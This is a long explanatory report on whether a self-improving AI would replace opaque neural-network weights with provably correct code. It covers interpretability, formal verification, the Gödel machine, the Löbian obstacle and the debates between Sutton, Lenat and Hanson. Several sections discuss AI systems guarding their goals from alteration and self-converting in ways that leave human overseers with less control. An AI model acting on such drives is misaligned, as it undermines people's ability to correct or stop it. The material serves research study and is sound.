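# Whether advanced AI would rebuild itself from opaque learned weights into verifiable code

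## What it would mean for an AI to rewrite its weights as checkable code

Recursive self-improvement is the idea of an AI system that builds a better version of itself, which then builds a better one again. The idea is decades older than any system that could attempt it. Most of the people who first wrote about it imagined software that reads and edits its own source code, and some expected such software to end up as clean code whose behaviour it could prove in advance. But nearly everything the AI systems of 2026 can do depends on billions of numbers set by training, and neither their makers nor, so far as anyone knows, the systems themselves can read those numbers as a program. Researchers disagree about whether a far more capable AI would replace the numbers with code that somebody could check.

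### Weights, and the short program around them

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers that represent a text or an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. Each weight sets how strongly one quantity inside the network raises or lowers another, and together the weights determine the network's output for a given input.

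Training sets a model's weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them repeatedly. A newspaper explainer, *Watch an A.I. Learn to Write by Reading Nothing but 'Jane Austen'*, follows this process in BabyGPT, a toy language model that predicts the next letter of Austen's prose. Early in training, BabyGPT had learned "the" and "you" but still produced words like "alingedimpe". In every round, the training program compares the predictions with the real text and computes a score for how wrong they were, called the loss. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The small teaching model in *the annotated microgpt* has 4,192 weights, so each step computes 4,192 of these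 derivatives.

The programs that train and run language models can be short. Karpathy's *microgpt* fits the whole procedure for training and running a small teaching model into 200 lines of Python, and he remarked that everything else "is just efficiency". His *nanoGPT* reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about 300 lines for the training loop and another 300 for the model. Running that code on a large amount of web text for four days, on a machine with eight graphics processors, produces the model's 124 million weights. Running a trained GPT-2 takes even less code. Carlini's *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2* (2023) presents a program that does this, with essentially nothing missing "except for the actual model weights". Stored as 32-bit numbers, the weights of the smallest GPT-2 take up about 500 megabytes, more than 150,000 times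 the size of Carlini's program.

Everything GPT-2 has learned is in those 500 megabytes. The same 600 lines would produce a model with different knowledge if they were given different training text. Someone could read all of Carlini's program, and even prove that it multiplies matrices correctly, and still not know whether the model will answer a medical question truthfully.

Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same distinction in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that developers set the architecture (the layout of the network), the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and that the network's internal mechanisms emerge from these. His colleague Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled binary, the form of a program that a processor executes, and the architecture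 to the processor. With ordinary software, somebody writes source code before a compiler produces the binary, but training a neural network goes straight from the goal to the weights. As Olah (2023) said in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

### Four things an AI could change

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "self-improvement" for any case in which a system helps produce a better version of itself or of its own outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". For a system built around a trained network, such a change could alter four things.

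An AI could change its training code and data, for example by writing a faster training loop, picking better examples or laying the network out differently, and then train a successor. It could also edit its scaffold, the ordinary code and text around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Chen and colleagues, who call the scaffold a harness, point out that anyone can inspect and edit it, including the agent, and they regard this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. Or the AI could change its weights, by training further on material it has generated or by adjusting the numbers directly. Current systems already do some of this. But after any of these changes, the core of the system is still a trained network, and its new weights are no easier to read than the old ones.

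The remaining possibility is that the AI would stop being a trained network, wholly or in large part, and become a program with a checkable design. The program's parts would be small and separate enough for someone to test or prove claims about each part and about the whole. The dispute over clean code is about this change. An AI could take the other changes very far without making this one.

Other papers use different categories. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) also has four, but they are models, context, tools and agent architecture, and the last three all belong to what this report calls the scaffold. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) writes the state of a model as θ = (A, w), where A is its structure and w its learned weights, and treats external memory separately so that adding to an agent's memory is not confused with changing its network. Both schemes assume that a trained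 model stays at the core. An older paper, Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), did not. It held that only recursive self-improvement could replace the original algorithm with a completely different approach, and do so several times. Yampolskiy added that no working software of this kind existed, and that if most of the code is replaced, it is hard to say what "self" the system has improved. He suggested thinking of the AI as building a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Wanting to be sure that the goals are the same is one of the main reasons given for an AI to want a checkable successor.

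### Readable, testable, provable

People who call a system verifiable may mean that someone can read it and follow how it works, that someone can test it, or that someone can prove things about it. These come apart, and a small example shows how. Here is a routine that sorts a list of numbers:

```python
def sort(items):
    result = []
    for x in items:
        i = len(result)
        while i > 0 and result[i - 1] > x:
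            i = i - 1
        result.insert(i, x)
    return result
```

A programmer can read it in a minute: it takes the items one at a time and slots each into place among those already sorted. Anyone can test it by running it on some lists. To prove it correct, one first needs a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. For sorting, two clauses are enough: the output is in ascending order, and it contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. (The second clause is easy to forget. Without it, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.)

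The proof relies on the fact that whenever the outer loop starts on a new item, `result` is in order and holds exactly the items processed so far. This is true at the beginning, when `result` is empty. It stays true because the inner loop steps back past every item larger than x and the routine inserts x at that point, so nothing before x is larger and nothing after it is smaller. The inner loop has to stop because i counts down towards zero. When the items run out, `result` is the whole list in order. The argument holds for lists of any length, including lists nobody will ever test. Formal verification is an argument of this kind written in enough detail for a computer to check each step, and it proves that the program meets its specification on every input the specification covers.

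The demonstration notebook in Karpathy's *minGPT* trains a small language model to sort. Suppose such a network handles lists of six digits, each of them 0, 1 or 2. There are 3⁶ = 729 such lists, so a tester can run them all, and if every answer is right, that is as good as a proof for those lists. But if the lists have twenty whole numbers from 0 to 99, there are 10⁴⁰ of them, and a billion tests leave practically all of them untried. Reading the weights doesn't help either, at least at first, because no weight or row of weights looks like "step back past every larger item". The network may have learned that rule, a quite different rule that works equally well, or a patchwork that fails on lists with many repeats.

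Each of the three meanings also depends on who is examining the system. A network that people cannot follow as a set of steps might be less opaque to an AI. Olah was uneasy with definitions of a feature (roughly, a unit of meaning inside a network) that mention human understanding, because they exclude features that humans do not understand. He preferred to speak of the independent units into which a network's activity divides. Yampolskiy listed the ability to inspect itself down to single neurons among the advantages that people expected an AI to have over human programmers. Anthropic's engineers can already look up any weight in their models, but that access does not by itself give them understanding, and an AI with a copy of its own weights would start from the same position.

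How much a test shows depends on whether the tester can take the behaviour at face value. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, which is somewhat informative but clearly unreliable. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improvement by strength, with formal verifiers at the top and a system's own assessment of itself at the bottom. By that ranking, an AI's judgement that it is perfectly legible to itself gives others little reason for confidence.

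A proof checker can confirm a proof that no human could follow, about code that no human has read, but someone still has to read the specification and agree that it describes the right behaviour. That is easy for sorting. It is much harder for the tasks that *Program-as-Weights (PAW)*, by Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, calls fuzzy, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether a picture contains an apple. Nobody has an exact statement of what makes a review positive, so nobody can prove that a program identifies positive reviews correctly. *PAW* proposes replacing hand-written code for such tasks with small compiled neural programs, which is a move away from clean code. However, a specification need not cover everything a system does. "This program never deletes a file outside its own folder" is exact, and one could prove it of a program whose other behaviour nobody has specified.

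### Size is a separate matter

The number of weights doesn't by itself explain why they are hard to read. A telephone directory also contains a great many numbers, but it is legible because each entry means something on its own and can be checked without looking at the others. Olah makes the same point with compiled operating systems, which are very large but which people who reverse-engineer software often come to understand. They can do this without trying every input because the code is far smaller than the range of inputs whose behavior it describes, provided they can break the program's memory into variables and find out what each one stands for.

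The 4,192 weights of microgpt would fit on a few dozen printed pages, and a person could read them all in an afternoon and learn very little. Each weight connects two quantities and is only a number until the reader knows what those quantities stand for. Olah gives an example where they are known, from a network that classifies images: the weights leading into a unit that responds to cars favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. A checkable design might well be enormous, even larger than the network it replaced, but each of its parts would have to make sense on its own.

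### Extraction and rebuilding

There are two ways to get from a trained network to a checkable program. Extraction turns all or part of the existing network into a readable program that does the same thing. Rebuilding makes a new system in checkable form from the start, using the old network at most to design and build the new one or to compare results.

Extraction is the most ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability, a research field that aims to specify a network's computation completely, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). Researchers usually study a network in circuits, small parts that each carry out one identifiable task. In Amodei's example, when a user asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one circuit leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another leads from "Texas"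 and "capital" to "Austin".

Finding a circuit is one thing, and knowing that it is the right one is another. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which asks whether a network's mechanism can be pinned down uniquely, defines the error of a circuit as

error = 1 − (number of test inputs on which circuit and network agree) / (number of test inputs).

An explanation or extracted program is faithful if it gives the same answers as the network on the tested inputs and also reaches them in the same way. A circuit that agrees with the network on 97 inputs out of 100 has an error of 0.03, but that low error doesn't show that the circuit is faithful. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild agree on nearly every sum, though they add in different ways. An unfaithful copy is likely to differ from the network on the inputs that nobody tested.

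Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it. Researchers commonly test a circuit by altering the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour survives. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that, of two circuits of equal size, such tests can give the higher score to the one that reproduces the intact network less well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that most methods for finding circuits do not rigorously guarantee faithfulness, and that a circuit can stop being faithful when the input changes slightly. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which merely paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed which circuit the method found. These problems matter to anyone who wants to extract a program from a network and prove things about the program, because the proof would apply to the network only as far as the program is faithful to it.

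Rebuilding avoids that difficulty. A new sorting routine is written independently of the network that used to do the sorting, and only has to meet the specification. But someone must know how to write the program. People have long known how to write sorting routines, but nobody has yet managed to write programs by hand for most of what a language model does, which is why developers started training networks.

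### Three views and four questions

The oldest view is that a sufficiently capable AI would rewrite itself as code that it can prove things about. The purest example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected score. Others hold that high capability depends on large opaque weights, so an advanced AI would remain a trained network and improve itself by further training. An intermediate view is that the AI would keep its weights for fuzzy tasks and move any tasks with exact specifications into verified code.

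People who hold these views disagree on four questions. Can a human or a machine turn a trained network into a program that works the same way? How much capability would an AI lose by switching to a checkable design, or how much extra computation would it need to avoid that loss? Does an AI need such a design to trust the changes it makes to itself, or would testing be enough? Would competition between companies or between AI systems leave anyone the time and resources to make the change?

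## The view that a self-improving AI would turn itself into provable code

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, set out the core of the oldest view in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Some people had argued that nobody could build a reliably friendly AI, because a powerful AI could edit its source code and remove any constraint its makers had put there. Yudkowsky replied that being able to change one's motives doesn't give one a reason to do it. He wouldn't knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. But an AI that wants to keep its goals could still damage them by accident while editing itself, and he looked to the makers of computer chips for a way to avoid such accidents.

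A manufacturer can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors once customers have it, so engineers prove the design correct beforehand. In Yudkowsky's description, a person chooses the next lemma (an intermediate result used to prove the final one), a theorem-proving program finds a formal proof of it, and a much simpler program checks every step. People overlook errors in long proofs, so a program does the checking. A person still has to guide the search, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length and an unguided program is unlikely to find the right one. Yudkowsky thought that a "true AI" might combine the human talent for large designs with the machine's reliability in checking them. It could then "remain knowably stable in its goals" through a great many changes to its own code.

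He offered this as one possibility and said that the chapter would not explore it in detail. In the same chapter, he also warned against inferring what an AI would do from what it could do, which he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it would do so only if it wanted to. The claim that most advanced AIs would convert themselves into provable code therefore needs an argument for why they would want to. Most of that argument comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro.

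### Why an AI would keep changing itself, and why it would be careful

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether a system would still behave as intended after many generations of self-improvement. He assumed there would be many generations. A better algorithm makes every later action more effective, whatever the system's goal, so nearly any goal-seeking system has a reason to look for one. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called this a drive, meaning a tendency that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have unless something explicitly counteracts it.

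The long reach of such changes also makes mistakes expensive. If an AI adopts a slow sorting routine by mistake, it can notice the delay and replace the routine the next day. A mistake in its goals is different, because the AI would use the altered goals to judge whether anything had gone wrong. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) has the example of an agent that loves books and somehow acquires the goal of burning them. From the standpoint of the original agent, everything it does from then on is a disaster, but the new agent has no reason to change back. Omohundro therefore expected a system to study itself in detail before editing anything, and to protect its goals from alteration. (He allowed a few odd exceptions. A system might deliberately add a taste for revenge to its goals, for instance, so that others would believe its threats.)

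An error in a successor's goals is reversible if another agent can correct it. An AI could keep an old copy of itself with the power to shut down a successor whose goals had gone wrong, and human overseers could do the same. This helps as long as the old copy can recognise the error and is still able to stop the successor, which becomes less likely as the gap in their capabilities grows.

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts that a changed successor is dangerous and doubts that an AI would build one. An AI that builds something more capable than itself takes the same risk that humans take when they build AI, that the new system may have different goals. Salib says the AI's choice depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger from a misaligned AI, and aligning the improved version. An AI that could see the danger but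 couldn't yet align a successor would have a reason to hold back, and Salib argues that the safer orders are much more likely than the dangerous ones. The older view could still hold later, because provable code would be one way for an AI to gain the ability to align its successor, and an AI that had been holding back would then have a reason to start improving itself.

### One chance in a thousand, a thousand times

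Suppose that each rewrite carries a probability p of ruining the AI's goals, and that the risks are independent. The chance that the goals survive n rewrites is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

A risk that is acceptable for a single rewrite can be far too high for a long series. If p is 1 in 1,000, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. If p is 1 in a million, that chance rises to 99.9%, but it falls back to about 37% over a million rewrites. For a 99% chance of surviving a million rewrites, p would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

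The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from one rewrite to the next. If the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves each time because each version is better at checking than the last, the total never reaches 1 in 500. The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent. If every rewrite has to pass the same test, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the test is worthless, that chance does not grow with the number of rewrites.

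Proof is attractive because it replaces many separate risks of error with one shared risk. A proof checker is a small program that checks each step against a few fixed rules. If the rules are sound and the checker is correct, then, as Yudkowsky stressed, a proof with ten billion steps is as trustworthy as one with ten. A human reader who makes one mistake per million steps would make about ten thousand in the longer proof. The remaining risks lie in the checker, the axioms and the statement the AI set out to prove. An AI could examine the checker at length, once, before the first rewrite, but the axioms and the statement pose harder problems.

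### Why proofs would call for a new design

One reason for an AI to rebuild itself, rather than try to prove things about its existing form, is that a program designed to be understood may be easier to verify than an arbitrary one. Yudkowsky pointed to Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers can still build chips that multiply correctly because they choose a circuit they understand instead of starting with an arbitrary one and looking for a proof. Similarly, civil engineers can't say of every possible structure whether it will hold a 30-ton lorry, but they can design a bridge that will.

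Rice's theorem is weaker support than it seems when the program is a trained network. The theorem concerns programs in general, including those that may run forever. A network that reads inputs of limited length performs a fixed, finite amount of arithmetic, so in principle someone could check every input, as with the 729 short lists in the sorting example. The obstacles are the number of inputs and the lack of structure that would let a proof cover many of them at once. Training selects weights for low loss, so they are easy to prove things about only by luck. The analogy with engineers therefore still holds, for practical reasons.

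Yudkowsky never shared the hope that people could succeed with networks they didn't understand. In the 2006 chapter he compared early neural-network researchers with alchemists, who had a recipe and a desired result but no account of how one led to the other. He returned to this in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", an essay from his debate with Hanson on the speed of AI progress. He argued there that ignorance of how a network works is a fact about the observer and can't be what makes the network work well.

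Omohundro's case for provable code had a different starting point, the poor quality of ordinary software. His *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) opens with a $500 million rocket that exploded because its software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. He also recalled about 30 lines of code in a programming language he had worked on. Fifteen researchers and graduate students examined them over six months before anyone noticed that an obscure sequence of events could make them fail. He concluded that people should not write software. Instead, a synthesis program should take an exact statement of the problem, the probabilities of the various cases and a description of the hardware, and produce provably correct code that runs as fast as possible. He defined a self-improving system as one that would apply this process to itself, using formal models of its own program, programming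 language, logic and hardware. No such system existed in 2007, though he knew of at least five groups trying to build one.

Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) extends the prediction to systems that start out as neural networks. He argues that any design would converge on the "rational agent" of economics, which keeps a utility function (a numerical ranking of possible futures) separate from its beliefs about the world. A system without consistent preferences wastes resources. For example, if it prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley, it will burn fuel driving in circles. A system that can inspect itself would find and remove such loops. It would also state explicitly any goals its programmers had left implicit in an algorithm, so that later versions could preserve them.

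But this argument leads to explicit goals, which are far from a fully checkable design. An AI could have a utility function ten lines long and keep its knowledge of the world in billions of weights. Even Omohundro's synthesis program needed machine learning to estimate which cases would come up and how fast the hardware would handle them. And the theorem behind his argument shows only that an agent without these weaknesses behaves *as if* it had a utility function, which need not exist anywhere inside the agent.

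Omohundro's argument also gives little reason to expect the code to be "clean". He described how a program can gain speed by growing larger, for example by treating common cases separately or storing answers in advance. At the extreme, the whole program becomes a lookup table. He expected self-improving systems to use optimisations too complicated for any human programmer to attempt. Such code could be proven completely correct and still be impossible for a person to follow.

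### The Gödel machine, step by step

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which Yudkowsky's chapter mentions as a related idea, is the most precise version of an AI that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The design is partly based on a 2002 theoretical result by Marcus Hutter, which Omohundro described to his Stanford audience. Hutter's program spends almost all its time running the best method it has found for a problem, and the rest searching for a proof that another method is better. On large enough problems, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible algorithm. The part of Hutter's program that searches for proofs never changes, whereas the Gödel machine can replace that part too.

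A Gödel machine starts with axioms stored in its memory. They describe how its hardware works, all of its initial software, what earns it reward and whatever its designers know about the environment. The axioms also include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. The software has two parts that share the processor. One acts in the world, initially using whatever method the designers chose. The other, the proof searcher, works through possible proofs from the axioms.

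The searcher is looking for a theorem of one particular form, the target theorem. For some piece of rewriting code, it states that

expected reward if the machine runs the code now > expected reward if it doesn't and goes on searching.

When the searcher proves a theorem of this form, the machine runs the code, which may replace any part of the software, including the searcher. The new software then controls the machine.

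This test is very demanding because a rewrite passes only if its expected reward exceeds that of continuing to search, which includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concluded that, given the axioms, every switch is globally optimal and the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

A Gödel machine that earns a point for every list it sorts might begin with the routine from the sorting example. On a list of 1,000 numbers, that routine may need 499,500 comparisons. Merge sort, which splits a list in two, sorts the halves and merges them, needs fewer than 10,000. To switch, the machine must prove that merge sort sorts lists correctly and runs faster on its hardware. It must also prove that enough long lists will arrive for merge sort to save more time than the switch takes, and that switching now will earn more points than searching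 for another minute. The correctness proof is a textbook exercise, and the timing follows from the description of the hardware. But mathematics can't settle how long future lists will be, so the machine keeps its slow routine unless its axioms contain that information.

So a Gödel machine skips any real improvement that it can't prove is an improvement. For a system in a complicated world, that would include almost all improvements. Nobody has built a Gödel machine that usefully improves itself on a practical task. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent named after it, tests its changes instead of proving that they help.

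### What a proof has to take as given

To prove that a rewrite of its code is an improvement, an AI needs a formal description of its environment and a formal definition of "better". If either is wrong, the rewrite can be disastrous even if the proof is valid, a problem called the specification gap. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, where a system doesn't work as its makers think, from philosophical failure, where it works as planned but the plan was wrong. Proof helps with technical failure but doesn't protect against a wrong plan, and it may make a wrong plan harder to correct because the system will carry it out so dependably.

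Defenders of the view can partly answer this by proving which goal a program pursues rather than whether it will succeed. Inspecting a chess program can't show that it will beat a particular opponent, since that depends on the opponent, but it can show that the program searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Such a proof avoids most of the need to describe the environment, because it requires only a model of the chip that runs the program, which behaves far more predictably than the outside world. The goal must still be defined, which is easy in chess because the rules define a win exactly, but harder for most other goals.

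An AI that only wants its successor to share its goals could, if those goals sit in one identifiable piece of code, copy that piece and prove that the successor uses it in the same way. It wouldn't need to know what the goals amounted to or whether they were good, whereas human engineers who wanted to prove that a system is benevolent would first have to define benevolence. This advantage is the strongest reason for Omohundro's prediction that goals would become explicit. The same proof would be much harder for a trained network, because nobody has found a separate piece of one that holds its goals.

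### Why a prover can't simply trust its own kind

Even with a perfect specification, a logical difficulty remains. An AI might reason from a set of axioms, T, and act only when it has proved from T that the action is safe. Before it builds a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs faster, it must prove that the successor's actions will be safe.

It can't check those actions one by one, because it can't foresee them all. If it could, it wouldn't need a faster successor. Yudkowsky illustrated this kind of prediction with a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, studied the problem of reasoning in this general way about a more intelligent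 successor. They called it "Vingean reflection", after the writer Vernor Vinge.

The natural argument is short. The successor acts only if it has proved from T that the action is safe. Whatever T proves is true. So the successor's actions are safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", designs that can approve successors of their own kind one after another without end, that the AI can't take the middle step. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem says:

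if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

In words, T can certify "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and we add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T doesn't prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. But "T doesn't prove φ" means the same as "adding 'φ is false' to T produces no contradiction", so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. This means that "φ is false" contradicts T, so T proves φ.

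An AI that trusted T on every statement could therefore prove every statement, including "this action is safe" for any action. Its rule of acting only on proof would then not prevent unsafe actions.

There are ways around this, but they have drawbacks. An AI can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. Start with T₀, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, and continue up to T₁₀₀. An AI that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, and so on, but the hundredth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another. This limits the number of rewrites, although the method was meant to make very long series of them safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discussed constructions that avoid a last step, for example by leaving the number of remaining levels unspecified in the axioms, though they didn't regard these as a full solution. Other work at MIRI replaced proof with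 probability. It showed that a system can hold nearly consistent beliefs about its own probabilities if it doesn't require their exact values, but the system is a mathematical object that no computer could run.

An AI could also settle for a weaker proof, that its successor will act only on proofs from T, as it does itself. It can prove this from the successor's code without trusting T. The proof shows that the successor is as careful as the parent, but not that either is safe. This may be enough for most purposes, since an AI that already acts on proofs from T has in practice accepted T. The Löbian obstacle, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called it, stops an AI that insists on proving everything, including its own trustworthiness, but it doesn't prevent narrower proofs, such as a proof that the successor will never delete its backups.

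### From weights to algorithms

These arguments took shape when it seemed natural that an AI would improve itself by editing its source code. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead describes modern AIs as grown, not crafted. A 2023 forum post, *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, had already adapted the older view to such systems. In its scenario, developers train an AI that surpasses humans in most fields. After perhaps a couple of years of research, the AI understands its own network well enough to write down the algorithms that the weights carry out. It replaces some or all of the network with those algorithms and then improves them directly, needing only its weights and "pen and paper". Because it no longer needs training runs, the cost of computing power would no longer hold it back.

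The motive has changed since 2006. Yudkowsky's AI would use proofs to preserve its goals, whereas the AI in the post would convert itself into code for speed and because code is easier to reason about, without any formal proof. The conversion would still help the AI preserve its goals, because it could see what it was changing when it edited readable code, but could only hope that a newly trained network would share its goals. According to the post, this offers a way past the reluctance that Salib describes, but humans would have less control, because whatever good behaviour developers had trained into the network might not survive the conversion. The manifesto *Provably safe systems* (2023) instead proposes that people do the conversion, distilling networks into formal representations so that they can prove the systems safe.

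The conversion is also the one rewrite that proofs can't protect, because a trained network comes with only its weights and no specification to prove the new program against. In the comments, the post's author doubted that a network's goals are written down anywhere inside it. An AI could test the extracted program against the original, but matching answers wouldn't show that the program was faithful, and any hidden difference could lie in its goals. Whether the conversion is worth the risk depends on how many rewrites would follow. If every later rewrite of the network would carry a 1 in 1,000 risk, and provable code would remove that risk, then accepting a one-time 10% risk lowers the total risk only if the AI expects to make more than about 105 further rewrites.

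Several readers challenged the post's stated assumptions, which include that a network can be turned into algorithms. One wrote that there was no known way to get from what networks do to an algorithm. Another argued that self-interpretation leads to a regress, because networks seem to pack more features into their weights than they have units. Interpreting a network would therefore take a larger network, which would take a still larger one to interpret. The author replied that networks appear to contain partly separate modules, which an AI could study piece by piece. This avoids the regress as long as the modules are separate enough. A third reader asked what the AI would gain from rebuilding itself. If acting like the explicit goal-maximiser of the older theory were the best policy, a trained AI could presumably do so without changing its architecture.

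The longest exchange was about efficiency. The author pointed to a small network that had learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) by a roundabout method. A programmer who understood the method could replace it with about three machine instructions. A commenter who had worked on neural networks for a couple of decades replied that arithmetic was a special case. When people plan, he suggested, they probably search through a tree of possible moves, and a programmer could write that search in a few lines. But the search's power, he argued, comes from good guesses about which branches to explore, and those guesses draw on a vast number of learned associations that no short algorithm could replace. The author countered that training might miss excellent algorithms that a designer could still find, just as evolution never produced steel bones because no series of small,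 useful steps leads to them.

Neither the author nor the commenter gave measurements, and the author's list had already described efficiency on existing hardware as perhaps its shakiest assumption. The example of modular addition shows that a network's method can be wasteful when a short exact rule exists, but it gives no reason to expect such a rule for judging a plan or recognising a face. The commenter added that a network can keep learning after it is deployed, while a fixed algorithm can match this only if somebody finds an equally good way for it to learn.

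## The view that capability needs large opaque weights

That commenter's claim that a planner's power comes from a vast stock of learned associations applies to planning what many researchers believe about intelligence in general. They think a capable system needs a great deal of knowledge about a complicated world. That knowledge takes up a lot of room however it is stored, and it can't be reduced to something that reads like a well-written program. On this view, an advanced AI would remain a trained network and improve itself by training better ones. Supporters argue partly from the history of AI and partly from mathematics.

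### What happened when researchers built in their own knowledge

The best-known historical argument is *The Bitter Lesson* by Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in one field after another. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and eventually a simpler method that used far more computation outperformed those programs.

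In 1997, a machine that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on programs that used human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech-recognition contest that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Neural networks have also replaced early vision programs, which looked for edges and cylinders. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build in only the methods that let a system discover such contents for itself.

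Sutton recommends two methods, however, search and learning, and only learning produces opaque weights. The chess machine of 1997 did very little learning. A program that lists the legal moves, the replies to each and the replies to those is short and easy to read, even when it examines millions of positions a second. So Sutton's history compares human knowledge with computation, rather than readable programs with opaque ones. His lesson is also about what human researchers can do in the time they have. An AI that wrote millions of programs and kept the ones that worked best would be searching on a huge scale, as Sutton recommends, and the result would be code. But nothing in his essay suggests that the code would be easy to follow.

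### Cyc

The longest attempt to do without learned weights is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. He wanted to give a computer common sense by having people write it down in formal logic. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave examples of this knowledge: nobody eats while asleep, a person's nose is usually visible but the heart is not, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such things out because their authors assume every reader knows them. By 1995 the project had taken a person-century of work and held about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten axioms.

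Lenat came to this after building EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that could rewrite parts of itself. It searched for better rules of thumb, including better rules for finding rules, and it designed fleets that twice won him a science-fiction war-game tournament. But EURISKO, like the program before it, repeatedly stopped producing new ideas. Both programs consisted of readable code, so opacity was not the cause. Lenat decided that they had stalled because they had too little knowledge, and that people would have to type in knowledge until a program had enough to read and learn by itself.

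That never happened on the scale he hoped for. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu wrote that it took 40 years, 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce 30 million rules, with no evidence of general intelligence at the end. That is about 15,000 rules per person-year, at roughly $7 per rule.

Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor would type a request in ordinary English, and the system was supposed to return suitable patients with the reasoning that led to each one, the kind of explanation people hope to get from a readable design. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* also lists the CIA and Goldman Sachs as clients, and quotes a former Cyc engineer who credits the project with techniques now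 in wide use. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, doesn't expect anyone to replace language models with Cyc, but argues that Lenat's goal of machines that represent common sense and reason about it still has to be met.

What we can infer from Cyc about an advanced AI depends on why Cyc failed. If it failed because human labour was too expensive, an AI could avoid that problem. A million copies of an AI, each working as fast as one of Lenat's staff, would write a billion rules in under a month. But if rules of this kind aren't knowledge, writing more of them wouldn't help.

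### Content or architecture

The economist Robin Hanson argued about this with Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson agreed with the lesson Lenat drew from EURISKO, that researchers overrated architecture (the general design of a mind) and that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He quoted Lenat and his colleague Guha, who had written in 1993 that people could get only so far by adjusting empty architectures and that somebody eventually had to supply the content.

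If ability lies mostly in accumulated content, no single insight will let an AI redesign itself all at once. Hanson compared a mind to New York. The city's land is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organised what stands on it, but nobody deeply understands why that arrangement works so well. Nobody expects to find a mathematical theory of cities that would suddenly make a new city worth far more than all the others, because a good city depends on getting many details right. Hanson argued that minds also have many interdependent parts and improve best a little at a time.

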